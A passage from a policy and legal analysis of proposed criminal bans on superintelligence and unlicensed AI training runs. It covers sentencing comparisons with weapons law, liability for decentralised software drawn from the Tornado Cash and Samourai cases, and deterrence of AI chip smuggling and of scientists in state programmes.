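It is harder to define which helpers should be liable. A general ban on funding could cover a pension fund that owns shares in an AI company, unless it required the investor to know about the illegal training run. A cloud company that rents out the chips, on the other hand, might escape liability. Under ordinary American law, a helper must intend the crime to succeed, so merely suspecting a customer is usually not enough to make a supplier guilty. The law could instead require the supplier, for example, to ask for a licence number before renting out enough chips to pass the limit within a year. A supplier who skipped this simple check would be liable whether or not he suspected the customer.

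### How the penalties compare with those for weapons

Sanders and Casar's maximum sentence for developing a superintelligence, 20 years in prison, is shorter than the federal minimum for unlawfully developing a nuclear weapon, although they describe the penalties as similar. Under 42 U.S.C. 2272, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing a nuclear weapon without authority faces 25 years to life.

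| Offence | Mental element | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing a nuclear weapon | Knowingly | 25 years to life |
| Handling nuclear material or running a nuclear plant without permission | Wilfully | Up to 10 years; up to life with intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation |
| Developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon | Knowingly | Any term up to life |
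| Possessing a biological agent with no peaceful justification | Knowingly | Up to 10 years |
| Possessing a listed dangerous agent without registration | Knowingly | Up to 5 years |
| Developing, making or possessing a chemical weapon | Knowingly | Any term of years; life or death if someone dies |
| Violating the proposed AI bans | Recklessly or worse | Up to 20 years |

The nuclear permit offence is a better comparison for unlicensed training. Like an AI model, a reactor has peaceful uses, and the crime is running it without permission. The ordinary maximum sentence is ten years, half the maximum in the bill, and prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully. A sponsor of the bill could argue that superintelligence might kill everyone and so deserves the weapon penalty. That argument is reasonable for a developer who knows his model is that dangerous, but a long maximum sentence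 is harder to defend for one who was reckless about whether his model could modify its own functions.

The bill's other penalties are unusual. Wilkins reports that it could bar individual employees from the industry for ten years. That resembles the export bans BIS can impose after a conviction, but it would stop an AI engineer from working in his profession. For companies, the sponsors promised a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. Dissolving a company would hurt staff who knew nothing about the crime, and someone would have to take over the models it ran for customers.

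Fines alone may be too small to deter developers. The Risk Evaluation Act would fine them at least $1 million a day. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 29 days on 100,000 chips, which cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Paying the minimum fine throughout the run would add only about a fifth to the computing bill. For a company that expected to earn billions from the model, the fine would be just another expense. A fine based on the cost of the run or the company's revenue would be harder to absorb.

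### The woman convicted under a chemical weapons treaty

A law that implements a treaty can reach people its negotiators never had in mind. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her husband had fathered her best friend's baby. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another chemical on Amazon, and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob at least 24 times. The friend avoided most of the chemicals but suffered a minor burn on her thumb.

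Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Like the convention, the statute covers any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, unless the person has a peaceful purpose for it. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed her conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Six of the nine justices held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons crime. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought the statute's words plainly covered her conduct.

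That disagreement shows the risk of copying an AI treaty's definitions into criminal law. The majority relied on the tradition that the states, not the federal government, punish ordinary local crimes. A student who trained a small model on rented chips could not count on the same argument, because renting computers across state lines is clearly a federal matter.

Some AI bills are as broad as the statute in Bond's case. National Law Review describes a Tennessee bill that would make it a Class A felony to "knowingly train" an AI to simulate a human being, including in voice or mannerisms. Nearly every chatbot does that, and a Class A felony in Tennessee carries at least 15 years in prison. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI products from China. According to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*, a person who knowingly downloaded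 a Chinese model could face 20 years in prison under the proposal. Prosecutors might never charge such people, but developers would have to rely on prosecutors' choosing not to.

### Restrictions on research

More efficient training methods can undo a limit on training operations. If researchers could train the same model with a tenth of the computing, a run that once needed 10^25 FLOP would fit within a limit of 10^24. MIRI's draft agreement therefore also restricts some research, and Scher accepts that new development methods could make it less effective.

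In the United States, a training law could conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. A limit on computing operations restricts what people do with machines, regardless of their ideas. Courts generally allow such limits if they serve an important public purpose and don't burden speech more than necessary. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But another court upheld a ban on publishing code that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the code did. For similar reasons, a ban on running a huge training program would probably survive a free speech challenge.

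A ban on publishing a more efficient training method is far more doubtful, because the government would be suppressing the idea itself. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, because he feared nuclear war. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the secrecy law was constitutional. An AI researcher could argue that the harm from a faster algorithm is much less direct, since it also makes translation and medical software cheaper.

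Congress could prohibit the experiments but not the papers. This would avoid most of the free-speech problem, but much of the research would continue, because useful experiments can be small enough to run on an ordinary university cluster and some advances are pure mathematics. The Harvard Sussex draft convention on biological and chemical weapons omits research for similar reasons. A country that omitted AI research from its law would have to lower its training limit as methods improved, which would bring more companies and universities under the criminal law.

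### Licences, notice and safe harbours

Many of these problems would shrink if the crime were training without a licence. A jury would have to decide how many operations the developer used and whether he had permission, not whether the model is superintelligent or could become so. Dutch prosecutors could similarly rely on a missing export licence without proving what Pakistan planned.

| Element | Possible rule | Remaining difficulty |
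|---|---|---|
| Act | Directing a training run without a licence | Later owners of the weights need a separate offence |
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations in total, counting earlier training | Better methods make smaller runs more capable |
| Mental element | Knowing the likely size of the run and that it has no licence | Managers may avoid asking about the licence |
| People | Those who direct the run, and suppliers or investors who knowingly help | Companies can divide decisions among many staff |
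| Attempt | A substantial step towards a run meant to pass the limit | Chips and data have lawful uses |
| Defences | A licence, written official advice, or stopping and reporting promptly | A developer may report only when he expects to be caught |
| Penalty | Fines for late notice; up to 5 years for an unlicensed run; up to 20 for hiding one from inspectors | Very rich companies may ignore fines |
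| Reach | Chips in the country, people directing the run from there, and citizens abroad | Foreign evidence and arrests |

The grading of offences follows the biological weapons laws, which treat a scientist who forgot to register differently from one who intends to kill people. It also gives prosecutors a lesser charge for a developer who knew he had no licence but did nothing to conceal the training run.

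A safe harbour protects people who follow a set procedure. As in BIS's abandoned 2004 proposal for exporters, a developer unsure whether the law covers his training run could ask the regulator first, and an approval would protect him from prosecution over the facts he had disclosed. Another safe harbour could cover approved testers, who may need to possess a dangerous model to find out what it can do.

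The main objection to licensing is that it gives officials a lot of power. A department could delay a small company's application while its larger competitors kept training, or refuse one for political reasons. Deadlines and a right to appeal to a court would limit this abuse. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also give the department complete access to developers' physical and digital infrastructure, according to Wilkins, so the Act would need strict rules about trade secrets.

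Even a simple numerical threshold becomes outdated. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised a different bill's 10^25 threshold because it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is probably right that ordinary companies will reach it as computing gets cheaper. But raising the threshold to exclude them would also permit more dangerous models, since better methods get more out of every operation. Wilkins reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would let the head of the new department adjust the threshold. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed officials to fill in the details of a crime, upholding a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs. An AI regulator would have to publish each new limit in advance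 and exempt runs that developers had already finished lawfully.

Congress would also need to state clearly that the law applies abroad, because American courts otherwise presume that a statute applies only inside the country. The nuclear weapons law expressly covers conduct "inside or outside of the United States". A similar clause for AI could reach an American who directs a training run in a foreign data centre from his home in Texas, or who moves abroad to do it.

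The Sanders-Casar bill could not normally reach a foreign developer working entirely in his own country. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Casar told Roll Call and other reporters that some people in the tech industry also object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek such agreements, but its criminal penalties would apply even without them.

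## Can the authors of decentralised software be held responsible for how it is used?

A licensing law is easiest to enforce when one company owns the computers and decides when training starts. But software can also run on thousands of people's machines with nobody in charge of them all. Prosecutors then have no operator to charge, so they may turn to the people who wrote the software, maintained it or earned money from it. American and Dutch prosecutors have already done this with cryptocurrency mixers, services that make digital payments hard to trace.

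### What the authors of Tornado Cash could control

Payments on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, are public, so anyone can see which account paid which. Tornado Cash hides the connection between the paying and receiving accounts. Its core is a set of smart contracts, programs that the network stores and runs automatically when someone sends them an instruction. Each contract holds a pool of equal deposits, for example 10 ether (Ethereum's currency) each.

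A depositor's computer picks a secret number and sends the pool 10 ether with a scrambled version of that number. Later he opens a new account and asks the pool for 10 ether, attaching a mathematical proof that he knows the secret behind one of the deposits. The proof doesn't reveal which deposit, but it includes a code that works only once, so he can't withdraw twice. If 500 people have made deposits, an observer can't tell from the proof which of them owns the new account.

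The new account has no ether to pay the network's fee, and sending it some from the old account would expose the depositor. People called relayers solve this by submitting the withdrawal for him and keeping a small share of it.

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov launched Tornado Cash in 2019. In May 2020 they gave up the ability to change the pools, so they could no longer freeze stolen money, refuse a withdrawal or shut a pool down. They could still change the website that made the pools easy to use. According to the law firm Venable (2025), witnesses at Storm's trial testified that he could have modified the code to keep criminals out, while his lawyers said the software ran beyond his control. Both sides were partly right, because screening on the website would have stopped careless criminals, but competent ones could have sent their instructions straight to the pools.

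### Roman Storm's conviction and the request for a retrial

In March 2022, hackers stole more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network for an online game. The FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that Storm, a founder of the service, knew hundreds of millions of dollars from the theft were passing through it and kept it running after the FBI's announcement. Prosecutors say a total of more than $1 billion in criminal money went through Tornado Cash and that its founders made more than $12 million in profit.

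A New York jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025) explains that the jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions.

The name of the offence is misleading, because prosecutors had dropped their claim that Tornado Cash needed to register with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that oversees money transmitters. They relied instead on another part of the same statute, which covers a business that moves money its operator knows to be criminal. Storm's lawyers argue that this part applies only to registered businesses, and that Tornado Cash never held its users' money. L33tz reports in *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says* that Judge Katherine Polk Failla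 had already decided that the statute does not require control of the money.

Storm asked Failla to overturn the conviction. In March 2026, prosecutors told her that they wanted to retry him on the other two charges (DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm*, 2026). At a hearing on 9 April, she pressed the prosecutor, Ben Arad, on when a lawful project had become a crime. Arad agreed that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime, but suggested that maintaining it was, because honest users' money makes criminals' money harder to find (DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*).

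Arad was right about the technology, since a thief is harder to trace among 500 depositors than among five. But his argument would criminalise any improvement that attracted honest customers. L33tz reports in *Acquittal For Storm?* Failla's objection that improvements to Windows also help both good and bad users.

Storm's lawyer, Brian Klein, said that at most 15% of the money was illicit and that nobody could say when Storm should have walked away. He also cited *Cox v. Sony*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in March 2026 that an internet provider was not liable for its customers' music piracy merely because it knew about it and kept serving them. Prosecutors replied that the case bore "no resemblance" to Storm's, according to Crypto Valley Journal. Failla rejected Klein's suggestion that Storm was at most negligent, because prosecutors had accused him of things he did and not only of failing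 to act. She did not rule that day, and proposed retrial dates between late October 2026 and January 2027.

### Alexey Pertsev and the Samourai developers

In the Netherlands, the Court of East Brabant (2024) had already convicted Pertsev of money laundering itself and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges held him responsible because he had developed and maintained a tool that laundered more than $2 billion, according to De Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*. They rejected the excuse that the code could not be changed, because the founders could have built in a way to act against abuse.

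The standard for intent in Pertsev's case was lower than in an American export case. Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison* quotes a translation of the court's finding that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that users were depositing criminal money. A Dutch court used much the same test to convict Henk Slebos's employee over goods for Pakistan.

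Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, says that nobody prosecutes a car maker when robbers escape in its car. The comparison is only partly fair, because a mixer's purpose is to hide the source of money, and Pertsev was still working on this one when police arrested him in August 2022. Her other objection is stronger. Nobody can change the pools and people still use them, so an author could be responsible for strangers' crimes for ever. According to DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, the appeal court had not set a hearing date by mid-2026 and will probably not hear the case before 2027.

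The appeal may depend on how the thieves reached the pools. Prosecutors said that most transactions went through the website, which the developers could change. But an observer at a preliminary hearing told L33tz, in *Pertsev Appeal*, that their evidence consisted of 123 records from one relayer over one week. If the thieves bypassed the website, blocking them there would have made no difference.

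Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, who founded the Bitcoin mixer Samourai Wallet, had more control over their service. Users kept the keys to their own money, but the company ran the central server that arranged each mix. Both men pleaded guilty in the summer of 2025 to the same kind of conspiracy as Storm. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) reports prison terms of five years for Rodriguez and four for Hill, in a case involving more than $237 million in criminal money. The Record reported that they also forfeited $6.3 million in fees.

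Rodriguez and Hill's own words made the case against them much easier to prove. In a message, Rodriguez had described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin", and Hill had recommended the service on a criminal forum to someone who wanted to clean dirty money. It was less clear whether the service legally counted as a money transmitter. Senior FinCEN staff had told prosecutors that a mixer that didn't hold its users' keys probably did not, but no jury had to consider the question because both men pleaded guilty.

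### Is code property, or speech?

The US Treasury tried to act against the software as well as its authors. In August 2022 it added Tornado Cash, including the addresses of the pools, to its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use them. Joseph Van Loon and five other users sued. The emergency powers act lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest, so the case depended on whether anyone could own the pools.

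In November 2024 a federal appeals court decided in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that nobody could own Tornado Cash's pools. Owning something includes being able to keep others from using it, and no one could do that with the pools. The judges wrote that the Treasury had "overstepped its congressionally defined authority", as quoted by the reporter Kelly. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

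The ruling covered only the government's power to sanction contracts that cannot be changed, so it did not clear the founders. The government can still sanction a person or company that runs such a service, or charge them with a crime.

Developers also claim the constitutional right to free speech. The leading early case, *Bernstein v. United States*, began when the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and the court in *Junger v. Daley* later reasoned in much the same way. An appeals court agreed with the judge in 1999 and found that the licensing rules gave officials too much power to block publication. But the appeals court withdrew its decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed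 its encryption rules before they did. The appeals court's opinion is therefore not binding.

Storm's prosecutors avoid this argument by saying they charged him for what the code did, not what it expressed. They rely on the ruling that upheld a ban on publishing code for unlocking DVDs. That distinction works well when the defendant runs a service and collects fees, but less well when the defendant only publishes code, because the code does nothing until another person runs it.

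### New policy in Washington

In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for what their users do. That August another senior official, Matthew Galeotti, said in a speech that "merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime". He added that the Justice Department would not bring new cases under the provision used against Storm if the software was truly decentralised and only its users controlled the money. These statements do not bind courts, and the department can reverse them. Prosecutors asked to retry Storm seven months after Galeotti's speech, although on other charges.

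Some members of Congress want firmer protection for developers. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would stop governments from treating developers as money transmitters if they cannot control their users' funds. The House of Representatives passed a version in July 2025 as part of a larger cryptocurrency bill, and Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced their own in January 2026. A separate House proposal would narrow the criminal statute in the same way. These proposals all concern money, so they would not help an AI developer.

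### Which facts made the authors liable

| Fact | Evidence in the mixer cases | Equivalent in an AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Tornado Cash's website; Samourai's central server | Power to start, pause or change the run |
| Money | Over $12 million in profits for Tornado Cash's founders; $6.3 million in fees for Samourai's | Payments, digital tokens or a share in the model |
| Knowledge | Public reports that stolen money was in the pools | A warning from the regulator that the run has no licence |
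| Maintenance | Paying for and updating the website after the Ronin theft | Fixing faults after such a warning |
| Intent | Samourai's advice to criminals; Tornado Cash T-shirts showing washing machines | Messages about how to hide the run |

The developers' continued work on the service after they knew of its misuse seems to have mattered most. Control mattered less than they expected, since neither Failla nor the Dutch judges treated a lack of control as a complete defence. This has a practical advantage, because if developers could escape liability by giving up control, they would have a reason to release software that nobody can stop.

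Fees are useful evidence of motive but a poor test of guilt, because a person can build something dangerous for free. Klein told Failla that Storm never earned anything from the improved relayer network.

### Training AI on many people's computers

Training a large model normally requires the chips to be in one building, because they exchange results many times a second. Newer methods let each participant train a copy of the model separately for a while, then send a compressed summary of the changes. The software combines everyone's changes and sends out an updated model. This lets participants use ordinary internet connections.

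Prime Intellect, an American start-up, finished a model called INTELLECT-1 this way in November 2024, using computers on three continents. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual estimate. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest such run so far, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 and about half the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Reaching the 10^25 operations in the Sanders–Casar bill would have taken about 21 times as many.

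Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run without permission, and a blockchain recorded and paid for their contributions. But suitable hardware meant about eight Nvidia B200 chips, which ruled out people with ordinary home computers. If the same approach worked on gaming cards that each sustained 5 × 10^13 operations a second, about 2,300 of them could reach 10^24 operations in 100 days. Each card's owner would contribute only about 4 × 10^20 operations, far too few to break any proposed limit alone.

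The coordinator chooses the model's size and data, starts the run and usually decides when it ends, so he is the easiest person to charge under a law against directing unlicensed training. Handing his role to an automatic program before the run reaches the limit should not protect him if he set the program to exceed it, since he had already done everything needed for the crime.

The code author may have written a general tool for training over the internet and never heard of the illegal run. His position then resembles Storm's when he created Tornado Cash, an act that even the prosecution called lawful. He also has the best claim to free speech. His position changes if the coordinator tells him that the run has no licence and he repairs its software anyway. Failla's point about Windows suggests a sensible line between an update that helps every user and a repair made for one forbidden run.

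**The compute contributor** supplies the chips. A volunteer might think he is helping a university, and a cloud company might not know what its customer is doing. Charging thousands of small contributors would be slow and unpopular, and most could truthfully say they did not know the run's total computing power. A better rule would let the regulator publish a notice naming the illegal run, and punish only people who knew of the notice and kept supplying substantial computing power. Investigators would still need to prove who owned each machine. Payment records could help, but the dispute over Pertsev's 123 records suggests that judges should ask how representative a small sample is.

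**The publisher of the weights** may have had no part in the training. Publishing is a single act that he fully controls, so he cannot argue that the software ran without his involvement. His free-speech claim is weaker than Bernstein's because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, although researchers do study weights to find out how models work. If he knows that the training was illegal, the separate offence of distributing a prohibited model would fit his conduct better than a charge of aiding a training run that has already finished.

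### Where the comparison with money transmission fails

A mixer's developers are accused of helping other people commit crimes, whereas the coordinator of an illegal training run commits the crime directly, because the training itself is illegal. Klein could say that most of Tornado Cash's users were honest, but every operation in a forbidden run contributes to the forbidden model. The argument that the tool is neutral is therefore a much better defence for someone who writes general training software than for the coordinator.

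Money transmission has also long been regulated, and courts can ask whether a new service does the same job as a bank transfer. But a prosecutor could not apply the money-transmission statute to AI training, even if the participants earned digital tokens, without showing that they moved money for others or handled criminal proceeds.

The most useful difference for enforcement is that training needs a constant supply of chips and electricity. Tornado Cash's pools kept working after the arrests because the Ethereum network runs them and users pay for their own transactions. A training run slows down when large contributors leave, and stops if enough of them do. In a run with a few dozen powerful participants, like Covenant's, the authorities might need to find only some of them. Once someone has published the finished weights, however, people can copy and use the model without the original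 participants, so arresting its authors will not remove it, just as Pertsev's arrest did not remove the pools.

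## Does the threat of prison deter people in smuggling networks and state projects?

Prosecutors usually act after someone has broken the law, and a case can take years, so the law does more good if the threat of prison persuades people not to take part. In the standard model, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, a person commits a crime if he expects to gain more from it than he expects to lose. The expected loss is the chance of punishment, as he sees it, multiplied by how much the punishment would hurt him.

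Suppose a broker buys 16 AI servers at $250,000 each, smuggles them into China, and sells them for 1.5 times as much. He makes $2 million before expenses. Smuggled chips can resell there for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Suppose also that he would pay $10 million to avoid a five-year sentence.

| Chance of conviction | What the sentence would cost him | Expected cost | Does a $2 million profit exceed it? |
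|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| 5% | $20 million (doubled sentence) | $1 million | Yes |
| 25% | $10 million | $2.5 million | No |

A 25% chance of conviction would deter the smuggler, but doubling his sentence would not. He breaks even when the chance of conviction is 20%, or about 17% if the court also takes back his profit. In theory, making the sentence five times as severe would deter him just as well as making conviction five times as likely, but real people don't seem to respond that way.

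### Certainty and severity

The criminologist Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely fell when teenagers turned 18 and faced adult penalties. California's "three strikes" law, which threatens repeat offenders with 25 years or more, did better. Arrests were about 20% lower among people who already had two strikes, but imprisoning offenders for that long probably cost more than it saved by preventing crime. By contrast, the threat of a short but nearly certain jail term was very effective at making people pay overdue fines.

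The speed of punishment also affects deterrence. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks it behind likelihood and ahead of severity. The three interact, since a certain but trivial punishment deters nobody. Two criminologists argue in *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) that most research misses this interaction.

Most of the evidence on deterrence concerns street crime, and smuggling is closer to fraud. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Fraudsters worry less than robbers about police on the street and more about auditors and banks. Brokers also plan ahead and can ask a lawyer about the penalties, so a long sentence might deter them more than it deters robbers.

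Research on corporate crime is a better guide to deterring brokers. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 58 studies and found no significant deterrent effect from punishment alone. Regulation had some effect on companies, especially when it included regular inspections, but the results varied. Only a mixture of measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. For chips, that would mean inspecting data centres and warehouses as well as prosecuting smugglers.

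### How much smuggling goes unpunished

The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Publicly reported allegations account for nearly 300,000 of these H100-equivalents. Almost nine-tenths of that comes from the Super Micro indictment and from press reports about chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Ting-Wei Sun's guilty plea supports the Super Micro figure, but the Megaspeed figure depends on journalism. To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI had to guess what share comes to light. Its middle guess was 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%.

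Other estimates are lower but of a similar order of magnitude. The think tank CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The ChinaTalk estimate built on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

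More direct evidence also points to a large trade. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers claimed enough stock to imply a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain most of that gap. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and institutes were still buying restricted Nvidia chips in January 2026.

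Even if a quarter of smuggling is detected, a broker's chance of going to prison is much lower. Epoch AI counts press reports as detection, and Nagin points out that the chance of punishment is the product of several probabilities. Suppose prosecutors bring charges in half of the detected cases, police can arrest half of the accused, and courts convict 90% of those arrested. The broker's chance of conviction is then about 6%, and his $2 million deal is still worth the risk.

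A broker who faces a 6% chance of conviction on each deal has about a 46% chance of being convicted if he makes ten, and investigators who catch him may find records of the earlier shipments. But he could make $20 million if he completes all ten. Resellers inside China face much less risk because selling the chips there is not illegal.

### Too few investigators

Raising the chance of conviction requires staff. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that the export enforcement unit he oversees at BIS had $122 million, 299 positions, and more cases and leads than its staff could handle. He asked for $301 million and 669 positions, and for 65 officials overseas instead of 25. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* reports that one export control officer covers all of South-East Asia and Australia, although many smuggled chips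 pass through that region.

Kessler was asking for money, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But a former senior BIS agent described similar problems in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). He said many agents might have 30 cases, and complicated ones take years. That delay weakens deterrence, because a broker can see a competitor profit for years before being arrested.

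More arrests would not necessarily stop people who have already been caught from reoffending. Nagin found that imprisonment has no effect on reoffending, or slightly increases it, compared with punishments such as probation. The National Institute of Justice warns in *Five Things About Deterrence* that prisons may teach people to commit crimes. It is too early to tell whether AI chip smugglers reoffend, but some nuclear suppliers returned to the trade after being prosecuted. Henk Slebos, the Dutch businessman who supplied A.Q. Khan, went back to unlicensed exports after his 1985 conviction, and Gotthard Lerch was working on Libya's centrifuges within seven years of his acquittal in a case involving Pakistan. Both kept their contacts and expertise, which a suspended sentence or a fine does not take away.

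### Why more prosecutions may not mean less smuggling

According to Dennis (2026) in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, American prosecutors charged eleven people in four chip-smuggling cases between November 2025 and November 2026. An increase in cases could mean that investigators are catching more smugglers, that more people are smuggling, or both.

Smuggling can grow even when investigators catch a larger share of it. Suppose smugglers make 100 deals one year and investigators uncover 5, then the next year smugglers make 200 and investigators uncover 15. Cases triple and the detection rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, but undetected deals almost double, from 95 to 185. This may have happened with chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China tripled between 2024 and 2025, even as prosecutors brought more cases.

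Cases also lag behind the crime. Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants in March 2026 over a scheme that allegedly began in 2023. A smuggler who quit in 2026 for fear of prison would not appear in any court record.

Random inspections would be a better measure. If BIS visited 100 randomly chosen buyers every year and counted the missing chips, it could see whether diversion was falling. The price premium on smuggled chips in China is also useful, since smugglers who fear arrest should charge more for the risk. But the premium also depends on legal supply. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 licensing rule could allow exports of up to a million chips to China. If those chips arrived, both the premium and the amount of smuggling would probably fall, even if no one feared prison more.

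Smugglers may also switch to routes that are legal or hard to prosecute. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States that obtained advanced chips. Some then leased or sold the chips to firms in South-East Asia.

### Scientists in secret weapons programmes

Fear of a foreign court often has little influence on a scientist in a state weapons programme. His government may protect him from arrest, punish him for refusing to work, or convince him that the work is his duty, so he doesn't weigh profit against a prison term as a broker does.

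The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme just before it signed the convention that banned such weapons. The Communist Party's leaders approved the expansion at the end of 1971, according to testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), and the programme broke the treaty from the day it took effect in March 1975. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under civilian cover, many of them in a pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat.

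Nobody tried these scientists abroad or seriously threatened to, so their case cannot show how they would have reacted to a real threat. But it does show how secrecy protects people from prosecution, since a foreign prosecutor can't charge someone who appears to be making vaccines. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than Western intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

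Many of the scientists also thought they were defending their country. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Soviet officials wrongly believed the United States was still making biological weapons, partly because American intelligence had spread false stories. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, recalls that when he was a young recruit, a KGB officer told him the Americans were lying about having stopped. In December 1991 he toured American sites and saw no weapons programme. The visit prompted him to resign soon afterwards, which no threat of prosecution had done, and he defected in 1992.

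Pay also mattered. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Biopreparat shrank dramatically and more than half its scientific staff left, many of them for better laboratories in the West.

Iraq's government imprisoned nuclear scientists who resisted it. Hussain al-Shahristani, a senior nuclear scientist, refused to work on a bomb. Saddam Hussein's security services tortured him, and he spent eleven years in prison before escaping in 1991. His colleague Jafar Dhia Jafar protested against the arrest, and the government detained him for about 20 months. After his release he led Iraq's effort to enrich uranium. Both men would almost certainly have feared an Iraqi prison more than a foreign indictment.

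Iran's nuclear scientists faced foreign sanctions and assassination. In 2007 the UN Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of two of them, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi. Abbasi survived a bomb attack in 2010, and a few months later the government put him in charge of its atomic energy agency. Fakhrizadeh kept working until his assassination in 2020. Israeli officials told the journalist Ronen Bergman that earlier killings had scared some scientists into asking for civilian work, but those officials had an interest in saying so. If the danger of death deterred only some scientists, a travel ban would probably deter fewer.

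The United States tried sanctions on a larger scale in April 2017, when it listed 271 employees of the Syrian government's weapons research centre after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun. A year later, the Syrian air force dropped chlorine on Douma. The sanctions may have persuaded some employees to leave or discouraged others from joining, but they did not end chemical attacks.

### What the China Initiative did to scientists

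Scientists within a government's reach react much more strongly. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Many of its academic cases concerned undisclosed links with Chinese institutions. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen. The department dropped the name in 2022 after critics accused it of ethnic profiling.

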